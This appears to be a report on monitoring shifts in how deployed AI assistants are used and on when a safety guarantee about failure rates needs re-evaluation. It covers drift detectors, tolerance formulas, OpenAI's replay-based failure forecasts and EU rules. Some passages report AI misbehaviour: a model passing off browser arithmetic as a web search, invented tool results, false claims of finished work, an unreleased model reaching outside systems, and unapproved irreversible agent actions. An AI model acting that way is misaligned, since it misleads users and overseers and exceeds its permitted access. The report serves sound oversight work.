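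These conditions are favourable because harmful prompts replaced harmless ones all at once. In a separate simulation, shifted prompts were mixed with other traffic and had to make up at least 20% of it for the sliding window to detect the shift in 80% of streams. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift in 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. If agentic use rose from 1% to 2%, a window of 100 sessions would contain on average one extra agentic session, too few to distinguish from chance.

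Greater variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms. Leong calibrated the KS monitor on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The results for CUSUM were contradictory. In one run on the mixture it gave false alarms almost constantly, and in another its false-alarm rate hardly changed. A company should therefore test any such monitor on its own ordinary traffic before relying on it.

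The betting test was no faster than the sliding-window KS monitor at detecting sudden shifts. Leong first found that the betting test had an advantage on weaker shifts, but it had received 500 reference scores and the KS monitor only 100. When both had 500, the KS monitor was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift, with a mean delay of 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The argument for the betting test is that it controls false alarms over an unlimited run, but this control weakens when the baseline is uncertain. In simulations, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with a known baseline and up to 4.5% when Leong estimated the baseline from 500 scores.

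An alarm in this study showed that the scores had changed, not that the classifiers had become less accurate. For one kind of shift, Leong's software cut off long texts after 1,000 characters, and the monitor still detected the shift even though 200 of the 300 "harmful" examples then contained only harmless introductory text.

### Finding uses that nobody listed

All these tests count uses from a list, so they can't count a use that isn't on it. The simplest sign of an unlisted use is growth in the "other" category, but the category won't grow if the new use replaces another unlisted one. For example, if unlisted uses make up 8% of traffic, and requests to clear inboxes rise from zero to 2% while requests for horoscopes fall by 2 points, the category stays at 8%. Ahmed proves that merging categories can never increase the score and notes that rises and falls inside "other" can cancel out.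 In a set of network recordings, every attack came from an address that the method had placed in "other", and the method could measure the group's growth but not identify the addresses.

A company can look for unfamiliar conversations by converting conversations into embeddings, as Clio does, and measuring how far each one lies from the nearest baseline cluster. It sets a threshold distance that only 1% of baseline conversations exceed. If more than 1% of current conversations exceed it, some of the traffic is unlike anything in the baseline. The company can monitor the share above this threshold with the same bet of 1% against 2%. This method won't detect a new use that is worded like an old one, such as inbox clearing without human approval.

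The company can instead train a classifier to tell baseline conversations from current ones, which doesn't require guessing beforehand what the change will be. If the two sets are alike, the classifier should be right about half the time on conversations left out of its training. If it does better, something has changed, and the company can then cluster and describe the conversations it most confidently labels as current.

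A small new use is hard for the classifier to detect. If it makes up 2% of current traffic and everything else is the same, even the best possible classifier can be right only 51% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 22,500 conversations that the classifier wasn't trained on, because a classifier can memorise its training examples. Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random and trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. It was 94% accurate on the training examples but close to chance on new ones.

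Zhou and colleagues combined this approach with betting. At each step, their monitor estimates from past observations when a change happened and trains a classifier to separate the observations before that point from those after it. The classifier then scores the next observation. The stake grows if the score is above the average for a calibration set, a small sample from before monitoring began, and shrinks if it is below. The monitor can revise its estimate at every step and still control false alarms, because it always places the bet before the next observation arrives.

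One version of the monitor used embeddings, and another had a language model propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. A combined version averaged the two. Zhou and colleagues compared them with fixed monitors, which tested either for a kind of change chosen in advance or for distance from the centre of the old data.

In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The version with questions detected the change fastest and usually found the right question. A fixed monitor given a written description of the same change was slow, apparently because the description matched the reviews' embeddings poorly. The combined version was fastest in two streams of bird photographs, one where yellow bills became more common and one where white crowns did.

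The third test used clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes and doctors correct them. Zhou and colleagues monitored the corrections for 60 days before and after an update to the scribe's model. The versions that used embeddings, alone or combined with questions, detected the change fastest. The version that used only questions was slower because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. Its questions still helped the hospital's staff see that doctors had less unnecessary text to remove, which matched what the doctors reported.

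All the artificial changes were large, from 36 to 65 percentage points, so the results don't show how quickly the method would detect a use that had grown from 1% to 2%. The alarm levels were also low for a large service. A level of 300, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, allows one false alarm every 300 observations on average. That might suit a hospital department but not a team that samples thousands of conversations a day.

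The method also needs a calibration set that represents normal use and a language model that labels observations consistently. If the provider updates that model without notice, the monitor could report a change in use that never happened. The experiments used calibration sets of only 30 observations, which was enough for reviews and photographs. If 1% of a service's sessions are agentic, a set of 30 would probably contain none.

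### Alarms for a higher failure rate

Many changes in use are harmless, and a team that investigates each of them will waste time and may stop taking alarms seriously. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a test that detects only shifts that make the model worse. The team chooses a measure of failure and a tolerated increase. It then calculates an upper limit for the failure rate on the original test data and a lower limit for the rate since deployment, which it updates as results arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerated increase. The team can check continuously, and the test makes no assumption about how use will change.

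This is close to what a guarantee needs, and the team can replace the comparison with a fixed limit, such as 10 failures per 100,000 turns. But the test requires true labels for at least some cases, though they may arrive late. A bank can get these labels because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. Usage data show that someone asked about a drug dose, but seldom show whether the answer was wrong or whether the person followed it.

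Rare failures make the shortage worse. If the hypothetical assistant's failure rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns, a betting test with an alarm threshold of 100 would need roughly 120,000 turns correctly labelled as failures or non-failures to detect the change. Detecting a doubling of agentic use from 1% to 2% would take 1,200 sessions, a hundredth of that number.

Automatic labels can partly substitute for missing true labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with a model's estimates of them and adjusts the alarm level to allow for imperfect estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that methods without any true labels rest on assumptions that are hard to check (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*). Those assumptions are most doubtful for a new use, since a model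 trained to detect bad answers in chat may not detect that an email was wrongly deleted.

Zhang and colleagues combine many automatic labels with a few true ones. Suppose an automatic judge flags failures in 6% of 100,000 sessions. Staff check another 1,000 and find failures in 5%, but the judge flags 6.5% of the same sessions. The judge overcounts by 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 4.5%. In experiments that included a language model judged by another model, this approach detected harmful shifts sooner than the true labels alone.

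The correction works well for common failures. But if 10 in 100,000 turns fail, 1,000 checked turns would contain 0.1 failures on average, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The company could have people check more of the turns the judge flags, but they would also need to check many that it passed.

The test can also be slow to detect a late increase. When use keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the limit with the average failure rate since monitoring began. If the limit was 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and the assistant had 5 per 100,000 for eleven months and 30 in the twelfth, with equal traffic each month, the average would be about 7. The test would probably not raise an alarm, although the current rate was three times the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to start a new test at every point in time, so that earlier good months don't lower the average, but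 each new test needs enough labelled failures of its own.

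## How much new use a guarantee can bear

A company usually notices a new use long before it has enough labelled failures to know how well the model handles it. In the meantime, it can calculate the tolerance, which is the share of all usage the new use could reach before the old test stopped supporting the guarantee. The tolerance depends on the gap between the failure rate the guarantee allows and the rate measured in the test, and on how badly the model might do at the new use.

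### The mixture formula

Let *w* be the new category's share of use. The rest, 1 − *w*, consists of uses that the company has tested. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − *w*) × old rate + *w* × new rate.

The formula assumes that the old uses keep their failure rates and their proportions to one another. If an agent drew the easiest questions away from chat, the failure rate of the old uses would rise too.

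Suppose a developer guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and its tests put the old rate at 1 in 20,000. The old rate is realistic, since *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the same rate for unsafe help with self-harm in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2.

If the developer knows nothing about the new use, it has to allow for the possibility that the model fails every time. The tolerance is then

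(0.0001 − 0.00005) ÷ (1 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.005%,

or about 1 conversation in 20,000. Hardly any real use fails every time, so a developer with some evidence can replace the 1 with a lower ceiling:

tolerance = (limit − old rate) ÷ (highest plausible new rate − old rate).

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 8.0% of cases in OpenAI's deliberately treacherous office tasks when it had instructions on when to ask for confirmation. If the developer took 8% as a pessimistic ceiling on the rate of harm in agentic use, the tolerance for new use would rise to about 0.06%. The developer would still have to judge whether that ceiling suits its own product.

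The formula can also be solved for the highest failure rate that a new use of a given size may have. The table gives this rate and the number of random test cases that, if none fail, would show with 95% confidence that the new use does not exceed it.

| Share of new use | Failures allowed per 10,000 | Failure-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 10,000 | None |
| 0.1% | 500 | 60 |
| 1% | 50 | 600 |
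| 16.5% | 3.5 | 8,500 |
| 64% | 1.3 | 23,400 |

A new use at 1% of traffic can therefore fail a hundred times as often as the old uses, and 600 test cases without a failure are enough to keep the guarantee. A new use at 64% of traffic has to nearly meet the limit by itself. These test numbers are slightly too low because the old failure rate is also known with only 95% confidence, so the confidence that the bounds on both rates hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. To keep 95% overall, the developer could set each bound at 97.5% confidence, which takes about a quarter more cases.

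For the same reason, the formula should use the upper limit from the test as the old rate. The invented chat assistant had a measured rate of 6.75 failures per 100,000 turns, an upper limit of 9.3 and a guarantee of 10. That leaves a margin of 0.7 per 100,000, so the tolerance for an unknown use is 0.0007%, or seven turns in a million. If the company had tested ten times as many turns and found the same rate, the upper limit would have been about 7.5 and the tolerance 0.0025%.

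Uses that the company has already tested can grow far more than untested ones. At the assistant's measured rates, health questions could rise from 10% to about 18.5% of turns, replacing writing help, before the average reached 10 per 100,000.

The tolerance applies to all new uses combined. Ten unknown uses at 0.004% of traffic each would all pass if the developer checked them one by one, but together they make up 0.04%, eight times what the guarantee in the main example can bear.

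### Finding a use that small

Few published reports could reveal a use that makes up 0.005% of traffic. With an aggregation threshold of 1,000 conversations, the sample would have to contain 20 million conversations (1,000 ÷ 0.00005). Such a use would account for about 50 of the one million conversations in the main sample that Tamkin and colleagues analysed with Clio, and for 12 or 13 in each of the samples of about 250,000 that Anthropic drew for its outside researchers.

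The threshold of 1,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Annamalai and colleagues, describing Clio, give 50 conversations as an example minimum. With that minimum, a sample of one million would be just large enough.

A large developer could afford the bigger sample, since analysing 20 million conversations would cost about $9,800 at the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated. But a small service with two million conversations a month would need ten months to collect that many, and the new use could have grown many times over by then.

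Testing the new use often helps more than enlarging the sample. About 300 failure-free cases would show that the new use fails at most 1% of the time. This raises the tolerance to 0.5%, and a sample of 200,000 is enough to detect the use before it reaches that level. The developer can only test uses it has thought of, so it still needs large samples to find the others.

How the developer draws the sample also matters. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods. In one, they picked conversations at random, so long and short ones had the same chance of selection. In the other, they picked the model's replies at random and then kept one per conversation, which made a conversation with 40 replies roughly 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with two. If the new use involves long sessions, the second method will find it sooner but overstate its share of conversations.

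### Users, sessions or tokens

Whether the guarantee still holds can depend on the unit used to measure usage. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people with personal OpenAI accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens. According to the table, if *w* is the share of users, taken here as 1%, Codex could fail about 50 times in 10,000 without breaking the guarantee. If *w* is the share of tokens, it could fail about 3.5 times in 10,000.

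Suppose testers run the agent on realistic tasks and find 10 failures in 10,000 sessions. Because this rate is per session, *w* should be the agent's share of sessions, and the guarantee fails once that share passes 5.3%. Substituting the agent's 1% share of users would give an overall rate of 0.6 per 10,000, which is within the limit, while substituting its 16.5% share of tokens would give 2.1 per 10,000, twice the limit. The share of sessions probably lies between 1% and 16.5%, since agent sessions tend to be long, but someone who knows only the shares of users and tokens can't tell whether it exceeds 5.3%.

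A developer that lacks the right figure and substitutes another is making an assumption. Using the share of users assumes that everyone is equally likely to cause a failure, whether they ask two questions a week or run agents all day. For a product with a few very heavy users, this understates the weight of the new use. Using the share of tokens assumes that the chance of failure is proportional to how much text the model produces. This could overstate the weight of an agent that writes thousands of lines of harmless code, or understate the weight of one that deletes a folder with a short command.

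Token shares have the advantage of giving extra weight, though only roughly, to the uses in which Claude has the most autonomy. In its June 2026 data on chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that the kinds of output that used more tokens also tended to leave more decisions to Claude, with a correlation of 0.68.

Turns also differ in how much work they request. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take an experienced person over an hour. If people started more threads and sent fewer follow-ups, the average turn would request a larger task, even if the number of turns stayed the same.

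The choice of unit matters less for some customers, because agents generate most of their volume and many of their users work with agents. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that Codex generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across the two products in June 2026. A per-token guarantee for those customers would mostly cover Codex, so the developer would do better to test and guarantee the agent separately.

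### The bound from total variation

The mixture formula covers one new category. A more general result covers any change in the usage mix, as long as the model's failure rate for each kind of use stays the same:

change in overall failure rate ≤ total variation distance between the old and new mixes.

The distance is the share of use that has moved from one kind to another. In the worst case, all of it moved from uses where the model never fails to uses where it always fails, so the overall failure rate rises by that share. For a single new category that takes an equal proportion from every old use, the distance is *w*, and the bound gives the same tolerance of about 0.005%.

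The bound is far too loose for ordinary shifts. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a move from coursework to personal use on Claude.ai, which gave a distance of 0.075. If the old failure rate was 0.5 per 10,000, the bound guarantees only that the new rate is at most 750.5 per 10,000. The limit in the example is 1 per 10,000, so the bound cannot show that the new rate is within the limit, even though the shift probably had little effect on it.

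The bound is loose because it ignores how rarely the model fails. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a bound that uses the average and variance of the failures in the original test, along with a different measure of distance. This is the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(old share × new share)), where the sum is over all categories. *C-RAG* (2024), which applies the result to models that look up documents before they answer, notes that the result holds for any model and any measure of failure with a fixed maximum. For the Claude.ai figures, with the rounded shares adjusted to add up to 100%, the Hellinger distance is also about 0.075, and the highest possible failure rate is about 130 per 10,000. That is about a sixth of the first figure but still 130 times the limit.

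A developer can get a useful answer if it knows something about each category:

change in overall failure rate ≤ total variation distance × (highest category rate − lowest category rate).

Suppose work, personal use and coursework each have a failure rate between 0.2 and 2 per 10,000. The shift can then add at most 0.075 × 1.8, or about 0.14 per 10,000, and the overall rate stays below 0.64. This bound requires a separate test of each category and doesn't hold when a category is new. It also doesn't account for changes within a category, such as personal use moving from recipes to medical advice.

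### More and worse failures at the same rate

A guarantee limits the failure rate, so the number of failures can grow with use while the guarantee remains true. At 1 failure in 20,000 sessions, a service with a million sessions a week has 50 failures a week. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If the service's sessions grew fivefold too, it would have 250 failures a week at the same rate. To keep the number at 50, the developer would have to lower the rate to 1 in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 failure-free test cases instead of 60,000.

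Growth in use matters most for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including such a failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations a week would have about ten every week.

The increase can also be uneven across customers. OpenAI reports that in June 2026, the 10% of firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. If failures are proportional to tokens, failures per active user at the heaviest-use firms also rose from 2.6 to 8.3 times those at typical firms, with no change in the failure rate per token.

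Autonomy makes each failure more harmful because the person has fewer chances to catch it. Anthropic found that Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The difference for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.37. A coding agent may run a faulty script itself, while a script written in chat does nothing until someone copies and runs it.

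Suppose an agent fails as often as chat, once in 20,000 sessions, but each failure does 20 times as much damage. The overall failure rate stays the same however many people switch to the agent, so a guarantee that counts all failures alike would remain true. But the expected damage per session rises by 19% when the agent has 1% of sessions, and to about four times its old level when the agent has 16.5%.

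To account for the number of failures, the developer can set a second limit, such as 100 serious failures a month, and recalculate it as traffic grows. To account for severity, it can set a much lower limit for irreversible failures. A lower limit leaves less room for new use. For example, if the limit for irreversible failures is 1 in a million and the tested rate is 1 in two million, an unknown new use can make up at most 0.00005% of sessions.

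### LENS: answer quality on shifted prompts

These calculations show what could happen in the worst case or under assumed failure rates, while two recent studies measured what happened when the prompts changed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built LENS, a test framework, from WildChat conversations dated April 2023 to May 2024. They trained small open models on prompts and answers from one period, user group or place, then tested them on prompts from another.

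The study covered 192 such pairings and trained 81 models from three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was compared with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. A larger model, GPT-4o, rated which of the two answers was better on 100 prompts per pairing. Seegmiller and Preum measured the size of the shift with MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the same collection scored 0.96.

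| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Prompts changed a good deal in about a year, but models trained on the older ones still won 37% of the comparisons. The disadvantage grew with the gap between training and test. Models lost almost twice as often when the users changed as they did over time, although the user groups were slightly more alike by MAUVE than the periods were. A monitoring team that ranked these shifts by measured size would therefore have put the change of users last.

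Part of this contrast comes from the design. In the tests over time, the oracle's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. In the other tests, their training data came from entirely different users or places. The results for users and places are also surprisingly one-sided for models that share a base and differ only in 5,000 or 10,000 training examples. A single automated judge made every decision, so these results need replication with other judges.

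A lost comparison in LENS means GPT-4o preferred the other answer, which may have been only slightly more complete. The losing answer wasn't necessarily harmful, so these percentages can't serve as failure rates in the mixture formula. Large general-purpose models are also trained on a much wider range of text and may perform better with unfamiliar users. The study is still a good reason to record who the users were when the company tested the model, and to look closely when a new group arrives.

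Seegmiller and Preum also compared 90 pairs of prompts by hand. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the answer's format, and heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly. The researchers chose the pairs to show the shift most clearly, so the examples don't indicate how common these habits were.

### Deployment Simulation: failure rates on replayed conversations

Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI method behind the GPT-5.6 forecasts, measures failures directly by having a new model reply to past conversations and an automated grader label the replies. After the model's release, Williams and colleagues ran the same grader on its real replies to check the forecast's accuracy.

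The study tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, and nine concerned the model's honesty and conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work it hadn't. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates.

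OpenAI reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that size. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

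A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay where it was with the previous model, did about as well overall. Deployment Simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories. It had an advantage in the cases that matter most to a guarantee, giving the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of changing conversations from errors caused by the simulation. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from December and January, then to conversations from its own first weeks in March, and compared the two sets of failure rates. Both sets used the same model and simulation, so any difference beyond chance came from the conversations. The largest difference in any category was a factor of about 2.5. Most of the biggest forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came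 from the simulation.

This is the most direct evidence of how much ordinary drift matters. The guarantee in the main example has a margin of two, since the tested rate is half the limit. A 1.5-fold rise would bring the rate to 1 in 13,300, which is within the guarantee, but a 2.5-fold rise would bring it to 1 in 8,000, which is not. A developer that expects the rate to rise 2.5-fold between tests would need a margin of at least 2.5, even if no new kind of use appeared.

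Failure rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In the median category, they varied more while one model was in service than they changed when OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI sometimes altered the models' instructions during that time, so changing use can't account for all the variation. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they used.

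The researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. These were conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. For chat, a sample about two years old from a different group of users gave forecasts that were worse but usually of the right order of magnitude.

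But all of this evidence concerns the same kind of use. The main study included only ChatGPT conversations and excluded Codex, the API, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files, where much of the new use was growing. The researchers say new applications, outside tools, world events and seasons can make past conversations a poor guide. They also warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

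The method can cover agents if the developer already has records of agents at work. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Because it would be dangerous to let an untested model act on live systems, another model simulated the tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs labeled the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to live services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

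There are no records of agent use to replay until someone has used the agent. The invented company could replay all of its March chats with the email tools switched on, but nobody in those chats had asked the assistant to clear an inbox. The replay would show whether the tools made the model worse at helping with writing or answering health questions. It would not measure how often the model deletes the wrong email, which is the new rate that goes into the mixture formula.

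## Signals that should trigger a re-evaluation

If the invented company waits for proof that its assistant mishandles inboxes, the new use may grow beyond what the guarantee covers before anyone tests it. The company therefore needs triggers, which are signals that oblige someone to re-examine the guarantee. Staff should write down the triggers and their levels in advance, because if they choose a level after seeing the month's figures, they can always pick one that the figures haven't reached.

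### Launches and permissions

When the company adds a product surface or a tool, or lets the model act without asking for approval, the model can do something that the old test didn't cover. The company knows about the change before any user does, so this signal comes earlier than usage data. Critics of usage monitoring are right that it lags behind launches anyone could have foreseen, so the company should re-evaluate before release, much as Anthropic tested computer use before offering it.

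A launch doesn't show how many people will use the feature or what they will use it for. Minor changes can matter more than announced products. A setting that keeps automatic approval on between sessions, for example, might remove more supervision than a new app. Outsiders can also add tools, as the developer of the unofficial Google Calendar connection did. The trigger should therefore cover any change in what the model can reach or do without approval, whoever makes it.

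### Lost visibility

The company can lose the ability to monitor part of its traffic when a customer signs a zero-retention agreement, when users opt out of analysis, or when people move to a cloud service that keeps its own records. This loss weakens every other signal, though it isn't evidence that the model fails more often. The company often knows in advance when the loss will begin because it signs the contract.

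When a customer's sessions are no longer retained, the remaining data can be falsely reassuring. Suppose agents account for 20,000 of a million monthly sessions, or 2%, and a customer with 15,000 of those agent sessions moves to zero retention. Agentic use in the visible traffic falls to 5,000 of 985,000 sessions, or 0.5%, although people use agents as much as before.

### New categories and higher-stakes fields

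A new use category bears directly on the guarantee, because the company can compare its share with the tolerance. It is a fairly late signal, since a category has to pass the aggregation threshold before anyone sees it. It will also keep growing while the company prepares and runs a new test, so the trigger has to be lower than the tolerance:

trigger level = tolerance ÷ growth expected before the new test is finished.

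If the company tests 300 inbox cases without a failure, it could tolerate inbox use in about 0.07% of turns. If that use doubles every month, and the company needs one month to notice it and another to test it, the share will quadruple before testing is done, so the trigger should be about 0.018%. With an aggregation minimum of 50, a sample of about 280,000 would be just large enough to detect that share. Without any test cases, the tolerance is seven turns in a million. Few samples could detect that, so the company should re-evaluate when the category first appears.

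Growth in the share of usage that can't be classified can be an earlier signal, because people may start a new kind of use before anyone has named it. But this share also grows when the classifier has less information. Anthropic let its classifier answer "not inferable" or "other" when it labelled tool calls. A rise in "other" suggests that the list of uses is out of date, but a rise in "not inferable" may only mean that customers send less context with each request, so the company should count the two answers separately.

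When an AI is used in higher-stakes fields such as medicine, law or finance, the same mistake could do more harm and may take longer to come to light. Anthropic points out that people can run and test code, but checking an agent's work in those fields may take considerable effort. In its sample of tool calls, no field outside software engineering accounted for more than a few per cent. A developer with similar traffic could still prepare tests for the other fields before their share grows.

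A field's name is only a rough guide to its stakes, though. A question about heart drugs may come from a patient or from a student revising for an exam. Risky actions could also rise because more people are running security tests on agents, with no increase in real danger.

The company can calculate the trigger level for a field it has already tested. For health questions, the average failure rate reaches the limit at 18.5% of turns, but the trigger must be lower because the guarantee also requires 95% confidence and the health estimate rests on only 16 failures. If health questions rose from 10% to 12% of turns, replacing writing help, the average would be about 7.5 failures per 100,000, but the upper confidence limit would already be about 10. The company should therefore set the trigger at 11%, which health questions would probably reach every winter. If the company tested ten times as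 many health questions in advance and found the same failure rate, their share could rise to about 14% before the data no longer supported the guarantee.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Growth in the longest autonomous runs shows that some people are giving the model more work between checks. This growth can start months before the average run length changes, as it did in Claude Code.

The length of a run also depends on the speed of the software. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute run spent entirely on writing output would take 18 minutes in fast mode, with just as many unsupervised decisions. Dividing the work among several agents also shortens runs, and a slow tool lengthens them. The company should therefore count the actions the model takes between human inputs as well as the minutes.

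A fall in human approval means people have fewer chances to stop a mistake, but other declines in human involvement can have a harmless cause. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

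Some supervision also starts with the model. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before it acted. If a new model version asked less often, users would approve fewer actions even if their own habits hadn't changed.

The share of actions that are irreversible is closer to actual harm, especially when combined with the share of those that nobody approved. Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls a month, 0.8% of them are irreversible, and 10% of those are unapproved. That makes 800 unapproved irreversible actions. If the irreversible share rises to 1.2% and the unapproved share to 20%, there are 2,400. The number has tripled although neither share has more than doubled, so the company should track the number of unapproved irreversible actions directly.

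### Incidents

An incident is usually the last signal to arrive and the only one that is itself a failure, but one incident is weak evidence about the failure rate. If the assistant handles five million turns a month, a guarantee of at most 10 serious failures per 100,000 turns allows up to 500 a month. The number of reports also depends on publicity and on whether users notice the damage, and a user may never notice that an email was wrongly deleted.

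The circumstances of an incident can be more informative than the number of incidents. If a user loses documents because the assistant tidied a shared folder, and the baseline record doesn't include that use, the company has learned that the use exists and that it can go wrong. One such case should be enough to trigger a re-evaluation. Near misses, such as a deletion that the user reversed in time, are probably more common and provide the same information with less harm.

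OpenAI reacted to an incident in August 2026 without waiting for evidence from customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards more urgently: an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own rules. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. These events concerned what a model could do during development, so they are evidence that an incident can prompt disruptive action, but not that a change in customer use would.

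### Which signals should act alone

If every signal could trigger a full re-evaluation by itself, the company would soon face too many alarms. Launches, lost visibility and the circumstances of an incident are facts the company can check, so they raise few false alarms. The shares of new uses and of health questions are estimates, but the company can calculate how they affect the guarantee. Any one of these signals should be enough to trigger a re-evaluation. So should an unapproved irreversible action, because the damage is permanent by the time anyone investigates.

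Longer runs, fewer approvals and a larger "other" category are less directly linked to the failure rate. Suppose each of these three signals has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, independently of the others. If the company re-evaluated whenever any one of them appeared, it would have a false alarm in about 14% of months, or between one and two a year. If it required at least two in the same month, it would have a false alarm in about 0.7% of months, or about once every 11 years.

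In practice the signals aren't independent. A holiday or a wave of new customers can move all three at once, so the real figure would be higher. The rule also delays the response to a change that affects only one signal, but the company can shorten that delay by following up a single weak signal with a quick check, such as clustering the "other" category or running 100 test cases.

The table gives possible levels for the assistant once it has email. The company would set the levels for the three weaker signals from its own ordinary months.

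| Signal | Level fixed in advance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch or permission | Any new ability to change something or to act without approval | Alone, before release |
| Lost visibility | 5% of turns leave the analysis | Alone |
| New use category | First sighting, or 0.018% of turns after 300 failure-free tests | Alone |
| Higher-stakes field | Health questions reach 11% of turns | Alone |
| Irreversible actions without approval | Twice the baseline number per 1,000 sessions | Alone |
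| Incident | One serious failure or near miss in a use outside the record | Alone |
| Longest runs | Twice the baseline number of runs with over 50 actions between human inputs | With a second weak signal |
| Human approval | 10 points below baseline | With a second weak signal |
| Unclassifiable share | 2 points above baseline | With a second weak signal |

### Changed use in the EU Code of Practice

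Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, a change in how a model is used is already a reason to re-evaluate it. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

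Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe how people use the model and how the company expects them to use it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are in effect triggers written in advance.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples of such grounds include:

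- one of the conditions that the company listed has occurred;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will;
- its use, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially, or will;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments have undermined the validity of the earlier tests.

Under the Code, a change in how a model is used is a trigger even if the model stays the same. Because the Code says "will change", a company also can't ignore a shift it has foreseen. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for a material change, and it allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update.

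The Code is stricter about changes the company makes itself. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Since the Code treats access to additional tools as a change to the model, connecting an assistant to email would probably count. If users started approving everything automatically, the company could update the report afterwards.

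A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have stayed the same. This exception leaves a gap because it doesn't mention use. An appendix lists the level of human oversight under "affordances and other systemic risk sources", without distinguishing affordances from the other sources. A company whose users had stopped supervising the model could therefore argue that the model's affordances hadn't changed and skip the six-monthly update, although the separate trigger for changed use would still apply.

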